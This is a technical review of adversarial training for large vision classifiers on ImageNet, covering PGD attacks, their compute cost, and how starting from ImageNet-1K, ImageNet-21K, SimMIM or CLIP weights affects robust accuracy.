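# Pretrained Weights and Web-Scale Data in Adversarial Training of Large Vision Models

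## Adversarial training and why it is expensive on ImageNet

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The developer alters each training image, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered image with the correct label. The method is one of the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but it is slow because the developer has to compute a new alteration for each image every time the image is used in training. For years, the amount of computation kept most research groups from using the method on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

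Researchers have since found two main ways to get more robustness from the same amount of compute. One is to start from existing weights, produced by ordinary training on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21K, or captioned images. The other is to run a very long first stage of adversarial training on web images with weak attacks that take little compute, followed by a short second stage with strong attacks.

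### Adversarial examples

The best-known altered image is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted the pixel values by about one brightness level out of 255, a change too small to see, and GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

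In their explanation, which is mostly arithmetic, a single unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by εmn. The limit on each input stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the output grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

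Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change does far less harm, because its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. Noise takes almost no compute to generate, but training on it gives little protection against attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%. Adversarial training therefore has to compute the harmful change for each image against the current network.

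### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and f with the subscript θ is the classifier with weights θ. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. δ is the change to the image, and the condition under "max" limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on this image within that limit. The symbol 𝔼 averages this loss over the data 𝒟, and the outer minimum is over the weights, to make the average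 as small as possible.

Nobody can solve either half exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate the inner maximum with an attack, then take an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack only finds an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

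### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, the limit is 4, and the step size α is 3. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit, so say this value begins at 102. A forward pass on the whole image computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value changed. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by the full step. If the sign here is positive, the value rises to 105. The allowed range is 96 to 104, so the projection Π moves it back to 104. For this kind of limit, projection means clipping each value to its allowed range and then to the valid pixel range. The next step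 starts from the new image.

PGD-K takes K such steps. The older fast gradient sign method, which produced the image misclassified as a gibbon, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

More steps generally give a stronger attack, and training against stronger attacks makes the model more robust. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large perturbation limit had no robustness to PGD. With a smaller limit, the loss was often so close to linear that one step found nearly the same adversarial images as many steps. This exception matters because the usual limit on ImageNet is small and low-compute pretraining depends on one-step attacks.

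### What the attack steps cost

Every PGD step needs a complete forward and backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as the pass that updates the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) state in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with PGD-K therefore takes roughly K+1 times the computation of ordinary training. Each image needs one forward-backward pass in ordinary training, four with PGD-3 and 31 with PGD-30. The passes for one image cannot run in parallel because each starts from the image that the previous one produced.

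Some papers give the factor as K. *Fast is better than free* (2020), for example, gives the time for N-step training as typically N times that of standard training, which leaves out the weight update. The omission hardly matters at 30 steps, but at one step it would imply that adversarial training takes no longer than standard training, when it takes twice as long. Measured factors are somewhat below K+1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for standard training and 5,418 for PGD-7, a factor of 6.9 rather than 8.

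On ImageNet, this multiplies an already large amount of computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD adversarial training at that scale, on 53 machines in parallel. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained with 30 attack steps on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Their ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, took about 52 hours to train, or some 6,700 GPU-hours.

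Early work tried to reduce this computation. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass and updates both at once. It repeats each batch of images several times in a row so that the alteration can build up, and shortens training by the same factor to compensate. Using four processors for two days, they trained an ImageNet model with 40% accuracy under PGD. However, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that work of this kind mostly stayed with small networks and datasets.

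### Limits on the attacker and measures of robustness

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Three are common on ImageNet, all with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. They differ in how they measure the size of a change:

- The l-infinity limit is 4/255. No pixel value may move by more than four brightness levels, but all of them may move that far.
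- The l2 limit is 2. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker could take four pixel values from black to white and leave the rest alone.
- The l1 limit is 75. This is the plain sum of the absolute changes, enough to take 75 values from black to white.

None of the three sets contains another. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 produces a change with an l2 size of about 6 and an l1 size of about 2,360, far outside both other limits, while changing one value from black to white far exceeds the l-infinity limit. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, train only against l-infinity changes and use the other two to test the model against attacks it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues do the same.

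Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack alters them within a stated limit, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the standard remedy, AutoAttack. It combines two improved versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the attacks are not tuned to the model under test.

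Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One ImageNet model fell from a reported 33.4% at 4/255 to 27.6%, while one of AutoAttack's improved PGD attacks alone left it at 31.0%. Many experiments in later sections use 20-step PGD because it takes less compute, so their results are not directly comparable with AutoAttack results.

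### Vision transformers and the number of tokens

The number of attack steps determines how many passes through the network each image needs. The compute per pass depends on the network, which for large models in this field is usually a vision transformer (ViT). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues built the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by applying a standard language transformer to pieces of an image.

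The model cuts the image into square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels holds 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into one vector, called a token. The model adds a learned vector to each token to mark the patch's position, and usually puts one extra token in front to collect information for the final classification. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives HW/P² patch tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patch tokens.

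Each layer then processes every token separately with a small network and compares every token with every other through self-attention. The network's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while self-attention's grows with the square of that number. The model works on patches because 196 tokens make about 38,000 pairs, whereas the 50,176 separate pixels would make 2.5 billion. Smaller patches require more computation because they produce more tokens. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists 256 for 14-pixel patches, plus the extra token. Shrinking the image to 112 pixels leaves 49 tokens with 16-pixel patches, a quarter of the original number, which reduces the computation for every attack step and for the weight update.

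In a name such as ViT-L/16, "L" is the model's size (Large) and "16" is the side length of its patches in pixels. The sizes below come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, except those for ViT-g, which come from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper on video models that uses the same family of encoders.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (Base) | 12 | 768 | 86 million |
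| ViT-L (Large) | 24 | 1,024 | 307 million |
| ViT-H (Huge) | 32 | 1,280 | 632 million |
| ViT-g | 40 | 1,408 | about 1 billion |

Later papers usually count ViT-L at 304 million parameters. Wang and colleagues give the same figure for their ViT-H/14, which looks like a mistake, since a ViT-H has about twice as many. ViT-g is also a different model from ViT-G, which has nearly two billion parameters.

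### Training images and CLIP

Four datasets recur in this work. ImageNet-1K, often just called ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images serve as the test set. Robustness tests with AutoAttack normally use a fixed subset of 5,000 validation images. ImageNet-21K is a superset of ImageNet-1K. Wang and colleagues count about 13 million images in some 19,000 classes, while other papers report 14 million and 21,000. People chose and labelled the images in both datasets.

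The other two datasets come from the web and have captions instead of labels. LAION-400M holds 400 million image-text pairs, with only light automatic filtering. DataComp-1B holds about 1.3 billion, filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion, and ordinary models trained on it have done better than those trained on LAION-400M. One epoch of PGD-3 training on DataComp-1B would take about 5.2 billion forward-backward passes, while 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K with the same attack take about 1.5 billion.

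CLIP can learn from image captions, which a classifier that expects one of 1,000 labels cannot use. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors and are trained together on captioned images. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. CLIP can then perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without any training on the classes in question. The user feeds the class names to the text encoder and picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's. In adversarial training, CLIP's image encoder can supply starting weights, and its text encoder can stand in for labels on web images.

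### ImageNet models in 2023

Ordinary vision models had grown much larger by then. Two years earlier, Zhai and colleagues had trained a two-billion-parameter transformer on a private collection of about three billion images, and their largest models still improved when the training set grew from one billion images to three. There was also reason to think that robust models needed size even more than ordinary ones. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks learned the task without trouble under ordinary training.

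Adversarial training on ImageNet had stayed at a much smaller scale. The best of the earlier l-infinity results that Wang and colleagues collect is from a Swin-L, a vision transformer variant with 197 million parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained in 2023. It reached 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Under the same attack, the largest model from Singh and colleagues, a modern convolutional network with 198 million parameters, reached 57.7% at the usual resolution of 224 pixels, and a plain ViT-B/16 reached 53.5%. All of these models were adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K alone, with two or three attack steps per image.

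Running the same recipe on far more data was infeasible. The Swin-L had processed 384 million images, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues estimated that training their billion-parameter ViT-g on 5.12 billion images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 250 times as much computation.

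## Starting from a normally trained ImageNet model

A group that cannot do more adversarial training can still choose its starting weights. Singh and colleagues replaced the usual random weights with those of a classifier trained normally on ImageNet-1K, a method known as clean initialization. These weights are free to download for common architectures, and they add no extra data because the classifier learned from the same photographs.

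Starting from a normally trained model helps even though such a model has almost no robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trained a ResNet-34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 until its clean accuracy passed 80%. Its robust accuracy was 0%, below the 10% it would get by always predicting the same class.

### Robust accuracy after 50 epochs

Singh and colleagues tested clean initialization on three small network designs with 22 to 29 million parameters each. ViT-S is a smaller version of ViT-B. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that starts from 4-by-4-pixel patches and shrinks the grid of positions in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses 16-by-16-pixel patches and a fixed grid, like a ViT, but has convolutions in place of self-attention. They trained each design once with its standard patch layer and once with a convolutional stem, a short stack of convolutions that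 gradually shrinks the image to the same grid.

Every network was trained for 50 epochs against two-step attacks at 4/255, with random cropping as the only augmentation. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack. Each column adds one change to those in the columns to its left.

| Network | Random weights | Clean initialization | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
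| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| ViT-S with stem | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Clean initialization alone raised robust accuracy in all six cases, by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points. It also raised clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. The ViTs and isotropic networks, which are harder to train, gained more than the ConvNeXts.

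All networks in the comparison get the same number of adversarial epochs, but not the same total computation. Fifty epochs with two attack steps take 150 forward-backward passes per image, and the pretrained networks also needed ordinary training to produce their starting weights. That training requires no extra computation if the weights already exist, but no randomly initialized network in the ablation got extra adversarial training to compensate for it.

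A better recipe for training from random weights also narrows the gap. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained a ConvNeXt-T from random weights to 44.4%, compared with 41.6% in the table, using one-step attacks for 110 epochs, or 220 passes per image. Singh and colleagues' network exceeded 44.4% only after they added heavy augmentation, when it reached 46.5% with 150 adversarial passes. The 4.5-point gain for ConvNeXt-T is therefore relative to a plain, short recipe, and it would be smaller relative to a well-tuned recipe for random weights.

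### Why weights without robustness help

Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit to the early phase of training. Adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimization problem, and some runs fail completely. A randomly initialized network has to learn to recognize objects while attacks disrupt the weak cues it has begun to use. A normally trained network already has useful features and a low loss on clean images when the attacks begin. The larger gains for harder-to-train networks are consistent with this explanation, but the ablation does not isolate this cause.

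Other evidence also suggests that the early phase is the difficult one. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a large perturbation limit slows the early stages of training, and that raising the limit gradually helps. Debenedetti and colleagues raised it over the first 20 epochs when training a three-million-parameter transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which increased robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%. With a larger transformer on all of ImageNet, however, a 10-epoch ramp added only 0.7 points. Singh and colleagues used different networks, but their larger gains from clean initialization, 4.5 to 9.9 points, suggest that it does more than make the first epochs easier.

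Strong attacks also seem unnecessary early in training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a schedule that uses one-step attacks for the first 70 epochs and multi-step PGD for at most 10 more. The rationale is that a network at the start of training fails against both weak and strong attacks, so training on strong ones has no extra benefit. Clean initialization goes further by using no attacks in the early phase.

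Allen-Zhu and Li's theory concerns what the normal weights contain. They model an image as a sum of a few features out of a dictionary of d, with about k present at a time. After ordinary training, the weight vector of a neuron has roughly this form:

$$w \approx c\,M_j+\sum_{j'\neq j}c_{j'}M_{j'},\qquad c\sim 1,\quad |c_{j'}|\sim \frac{k}{d}$$

Mⱼ is the feature that the neuron has learned to detect. The sum, called a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other feature. On a clean image x, the traces mostly cancel, and the mixture changes the neuron's output by about (k/d)‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. An attacker can choose a change δ that lines up with all the traces at once, so that many tiny contributions add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda example. The output then moves by about (k/√d)‖δ‖. If x and δ have the same length, the attacker's change has √d times the effect,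 or 100 times if d is 10,000.

On this account, ordinary training already produces most of what a robust classifier needs, and adversarial training only removes the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights at different stages of training, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For most neurons, the similarity was below about 0.2 between the random initial weights and the normally trained ones, and above about 0.8 between the normally trained weights and those after further adversarial training. The adversarial stage raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42% but lowered its clean accuracy somewhat.

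The proof covers two-layer networks on artificial data. The high similarity is also less surprising because adversarial training started from the normally trained weights.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, are less favourable to normally trained weights. In their model, each class has a strong robust feature that appears in few patches, such as a cat's ears, and a weak non-robust feature spread over many patches, such as a texture. Ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust features, and adversarial training from random weights begins the same way. In a simulation on artificial data, the network reached perfect clean accuracy while its robust accuracy stayed at zero, and it started to learn robust features only after about 150 of 1,000 rounds.

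If large networks behave like this, clean initialization replaces a phase in which adversarial training learns much the same things using more compute. But the normally trained weights would then contain little of the robust classifier that Allen-Zhu and Li find in them. ImageNet results do not settle the disagreement. If clean initialization only saves time, a randomly initialized network should catch up when it trains for long enough. Singh and colleagues' 300-epoch experiments do not test this because they all started from normally trained weights.

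In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) ran a smaller experiment that removed clean initialization from their complete method. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 56.8% to 55.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5%. They argue that the normal weights spare the network from relearning features. The effect is probably small here because their method also trains the network to match the normal model's predictions, so it receives much of the same knowledge even without those weights.

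Better normally trained models do not make better starting points, so a low clean loss cannot be all that matters. In Singh and colleagues' tests, weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K changed robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Heavy augmentation and longer training

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Basic augmentation crops and flips them. Heavy augmentation adds stronger methods: RandAugment applies random colour and shape changes, MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. Ordinary training of ViTs and ConvNeXts relies on these methods.

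Heavy data augmentation hurt adversarial training from random weights. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with the standard heavy recipe, its accuracy ended at 0.08%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. Raising the perturbation limit gradually did not help. A transformer, XCiT-S12, did train with the heavy recipe but reached only 28.7% robust accuracy, compared with 41.8% under their own lighter recipe. Lighter augmentation accounted for 9.4 points of that 13.1-point difference. They therefore recommended light augmentation, and suggested that heavily altered images use up capacity the network needs for robustness.

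Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights. The same architecture trained with all of it from the first epoch when it started from normally trained weights, and it gained 4.9 points, or 5.3 with the stem. Because the network was no larger, the earlier failures cannot be due only to a lack of capacity, and the starting weights were at least part of the problem.

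Heavy augmentation can also work when training starts from random weights. An earlier group used it to train the much larger ViT-B for 300 epochs, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to a slower increase in the learning rate at the start. With clean initialization, small networks can also benefit from heavy augmentation in short runs.

The gain from augmentation depended strongly on the architecture. ConvNeXt-T improved by 11.5 points in total, of which 4.5 came from initialization, 4.9 from augmentation and 2.1 from extending training to 300 epochs. ViT-S with the stem improved by 13.7 points, with initialization adding 9.9, augmentation subtracting 0.3 and longer training adding 4.1. Adding heavy augmentation to 50-epoch training changed each of the four ViTs and isotropic networks by at most half a point. Singh and colleagues argue that these networks need longer training to benefit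 from it. That is plausible, but they did not run 300 epochs with basic augmentation, so the gains in the last column of the table may come from the extra epochs alone.

Other settings also do not carry over between starting points. Debenedetti and colleagues got their best results with a weight decay of 0.5, but the same value cut Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with stem from 47.5% to 27.5%. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, so a strong setting may erase the copied weights, although the two recipes also differ in augmentation.

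The 49.5% that this network reached after 300 epochs was a very good result for its size in 2023. It is now near the middle of the 30 robust ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares, whose robust accuracy at 4/255 ranges from 26% to 64%.

### Architectures without pretrained weights

Nobody had published normally trained weights for the networks with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues made their own. They gave the stem random weights, copied all the other layers from the published model, and trained the whole network normally with heavy augmentation. The small networks trained for 100 epochs and the larger ones for 50, which brought clean accuracy to within about one point of the published models. The training works quickly because the stem adds only 0.1% to the parameters of ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% to those of ViT-S.

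Copying the pretrained layers seems to matter more than the normal training that follows. While choosing a stem design, Singh and colleagues skipped the normal training and began adversarial training with copied layers and a random stem. With the design they later adopted, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2% this way, compared with 47.5% after the full procedure, and ViT-S reached 43.3%, compared with 44.0%. Both differences are about a point and come from single runs. The 100 normal epochs take as many passes as 33 more epochs of two-step adversarial training, and it is unclear which would help more.

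### Moving to a larger perturbation limit

The same idea works for a stronger attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues trained their XCiT networks from scratch at a limit of 8/255 for 110 epochs. Singh and colleagues instead took networks that were already robust at 4/255 and fine-tuned them at 8/255 for 25 epochs, with a peak learning rate one tenth of the original. They reasoned that these networks already resist some of the larger attacks and need only small changes.

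A ConvNeXt-B with stem (89 million parameters) reached 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 after fine-tuning. The best earlier result was 28.7%, from an XCiT-L with 104 million parameters. The ConvNeXt-T with stem also beat that result, reaching 29.6% with only 29 million parameters.

Much of the ConvNeXt-B's lead probably existed before the fine-tuning. Another copy, trained only at 4/255, for 250 epochs, already scored 30.4% at 8/255. The fine-tuned copy started from a 50-epoch version, so its exact gain is unknown, but a fair guess is three points or somewhat more. Clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.7%. These results show that starting from a robust 4/255 model can produce robustness at 8/255 with little extra training. They don't show whether it is the best way, because Singh and colleagues did not train a ConvNeXt at 8/255 from the beginning.

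### Short fine-tuning and small datasets

Twenty-five epochs are enough to take a robust model from 4/255 to 8/255, and *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) proposed using a short run to make a normal model robust as well. According to Singh and colleagues, however, short fine-tuning of normal models had not matched full adversarial training. Their own networks kept improving between 50 and 300 epochs, which also suggests that clean initialization shortens adversarial training but doesn't replace it.

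Fine-tuning only part of the network works even less well. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adapted pretrained models to new tasks with methods that update only a small share of the weights. All of these methods failed or did much worse when they started from a normal model than from a robust one. This makes sense if the non-robust part is spread across the weights of the whole network, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose.

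When all weights can change, normally trained ImageNet models are a common starting point for adversarial training on smaller datasets. *S2O* (2026) starts from them and uses 40 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) ranked many combinations of starting weights and training methods after only five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. A normally trained ViT-B ranked first among the large models, but the top three overall were medium-sized models whose starting weights were already robust.

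Results on small datasets can also be very poor. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six normally trained models on five datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. With attacks at 4/255 from the first epoch, a Swin transformer ended with 7.7% clean accuracy on the aircraft dataset. It learned almost nothing about the new classes for more than 30 of the 50 epochs. They then tried training normally for 12 epochs and gradually raising the attack limit to the full 4/255 by epoch 37. Clean accuracy rose to 73.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 32.0%.

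The attack strength has to increase gradually. On the car dataset, the same network reached 84.7% clean accuracy with the gradual schedule, but only 1.9% when the attacks went from nothing to full strength after epoch 12. It never recovered, even though it had already learned the task and its clean loss must have been low when the attacks began.

Singh and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for their ImageNet networks, which go through the same sudden change and do well. The learning rate may explain the difference. On ImageNet, it starts low when the attacks begin and takes 10 epochs or more to peak, so the first adversarial updates are small. In the car experiment, the attacks began partway through a single schedule, when the learning rate was still high. ImageNet also has far more images, which could help a damaged network recover. Neither group tested these possibilities.

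## Starting from ImageNet-21k or CLIP weights

If ordinary training on ImageNet-1K gives adversarial training a good start, ordinary training on more images might give it a better one. More data clearly helps normal classifiers. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 85.8% for a ConvNeXt-B and from 75.8% to 84.6% for a ViT-B.

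Very little of this advantage survives adversarial training. Singh and colleagues repeated their adversarial training with published weights from models that had learned from ImageNet-21K first and ImageNet-1K afterwards. Compared with weights from ImageNet-1K alone, robust accuracy under AutoAttack changed as follows:

| Network | Adversarial epochs | Robust accuracy from ImageNet-21K weights | Change in points |
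|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 46.7% | +0.2 |
| ViT-B | 50 | 49.6% | −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 48.3% | −0.3 |

The largest of these differences is 20 of the 5,000 test images, and a second training run could easily reverse it. Clean accuracy barely changed either. One possible reason is that both sets of weights finished their ordinary training on the same ImageNet-1K photographs, which may have made them more alike. Singh and colleagues add that an earlier group saw no difference between the two datasets when training robust CIFAR-10 models.

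### ImageNet-21K and SimMIM weights against random weights

Liu and colleagues tested whether pretrained weights beat random ones. They adversarially trained a Swin-B, which has about 88 million parameters, from three starting points: random weights, ImageNet-21K weights, and SimMIM weights. SimMIM, a form of masked image modelling, hides random patches of an image and trains the network to predict the missing pixels, so it needs no labels. They also trained a ViT-B from random weights and from the weights of CLIP's image encoder. All training used PGD-3 attacks at 4/255.

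| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

These figures come from 1,000 test images, so the 0.1-point lead of the ImageNet-21K weights under AutoAttack amounts to a single image. SimMIM's 1.4-point deficit could also be due to chance. When Singh and colleagues retested the randomly initialized Swin-B on the usual 5,000 images, its robust accuracy was 56.2%, more than a point below the original figure. Only the CLIP difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

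Liu and colleagues found that robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose much faster during adversarial training from ImageNet-21K weights than from random ones. By epoch 100, the pretrained network was about as robust as the one trained from random weights for the full 300 epochs. With SimMIM weights, robust accuracy stayed close to that of the run from random weights. Clean accuracy in the ImageNet-21K run fell at first and recovered only partly, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the network forgetting some of what it learned from ordinary training on the larger dataset.

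This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' results. They found no further gain from ImageNet-21K weights over ImageNet-1K weights, which already provide a head start. Liu and colleagues instead compared ImageNet-21K weights with training from scratch, and found a gain in speed. Both findings would follow if adversarial training benefits from general visual features, and ImageNet-1K is large enough for a model to learn them. However, neither group compared all three starting points under one recipe, so ImageNet-21K weights may still be slightly faster than ImageNet-1K weights.

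Singh and colleagues' experiments left open whether clean initialization does anything beyond saving time, but in Liu and colleagues' Swin-B experiment, the randomly initialized network caught up with the pretrained one.

A rough comparison across the two studies agrees with this. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B started from ImageNet-1K weights and reached 50.0% after 50 epochs with two attack steps, or 150 forward-backward passes per image. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B started from random weights and reached 49.7% after 300 epochs with three attack steps, or 1,200 passes, eight times as many. The real saving is probably smaller, because the second network may have neared its final accuracy well before training ended. Liu and colleagues' recipe was also not the best available, since another group's ViT-B reached 53.5% in 300 epochs from random weights.

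Augmentation affected final robustness far more than ImageNet-21K or SimMIM weights did. On the smaller Swin-S, again starting from random weights, Liu and colleagues' plain recipe reached 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. RandAugment raised this to 49.7%, and adding MixUp raised it to 54.9%. This is further evidence that heavy augmentation can work when training starts from random weights and the schedule is long.

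### Which of the benchmark's robust models used pretrained weights

Liu and colleagues do not list the starting weights of every robust model in their benchmark. The Swin-S, Swin-B and ViT-B in their main comparison almost certainly started from random weights, because they have the same clean and AutoAttack accuracy as the networks listed without pretraining in the ablation.

Liu and colleagues' most robust model, a Swin-L, was adversarially trained only on ImageNet-1K, but it probably started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a dataset ten times as large. Their benchmark contains no Swin-L trained normally on ImageNet-1K alone, only one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and they credit ImageNet-21K weights in their conclusion with making robust training of larger models practical. The same Swin-L had the highest robust accuracy of the earlier models in Wang and colleagues' comparison,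 at 59.6%. Liu and colleagues measured 62.3% on their own smaller sample.

If the Swin-L started from ImageNet-21K weights, its five-point lead over the Swin-B in Liu and colleagues' tests could come from its larger size, its starting weights, or both. The Swin-B experiment suggests that size explains most of the lead, since ImageNet-21K weights did not measurably improve that model's final robustness. Nobody has published the same test for a Swin-L in this benchmark, and a larger network might benefit more from the extra data.

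### CLIP's image encoder as a starting point

CLIP learned from many more images than ImageNet-21K contains, and its features transfer well to other tasks. But the ViT-B that started from CLIP weights ended 6.9 points less robust than one started from random weights, and 5.7 points less accurate on clean images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's image encoder having learned to match captions, which leaves it poorly suited to its task without the text encoder. In their training curves, the network seemed to be learning almost from scratch.

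In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues also found CLIP weights to be a poor starting point. They used seven-step attacks at 8/255 to adversarially fine-tune all the weights of two networks on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects with fewer than 15,000 training images in their split. They started from normal weights trained on ImageNet-1K, CLIP weights trained on a two-billion-pair version of LAION, and robust weights from Liu and colleagues' project. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD-10 at 8/255.

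| Network and dataset | Normal ImageNet-1K weights | CLIP weights | Robust ImageNet-1K weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 50.5 | 45.3 | 51.6 |
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 25.9 | 5.3 | 36.7 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | not tested | 59.1 |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 34.8 | not tested | 49.1 |

CLIP weights did worse than normally trained ImageNet-1K weights on both datasets, despite CLIP's larger pretraining dataset. On Caltech256, CLIP's clean accuracy was also much lower, at 37.2% against 52.8%. More pretraining data therefore did not make up for the lack of robustness.

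It is less clear that the captions are the cause. The learning rate could also be responsible, because large early updates can destroy pretrained features before the network can use them. Liu and colleagues report one base learning rate for their transformers. Hua and colleagues searched over four values for full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized final layer, but the lowest was 0.0001. They went ten times lower only in later experiments with robust weights. A gentler schedule might preserve more of CLIP's pretrained features, and neither study rules this out.

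Both studies also discard the text encoder and train an ordinary classifier. TeCoA and FARE, two methods for adversarially fine-tuning CLIP, keep the image encoder compatible with the text encoder, so these poor results do not apply to them.

### Robustness before any adversarial training

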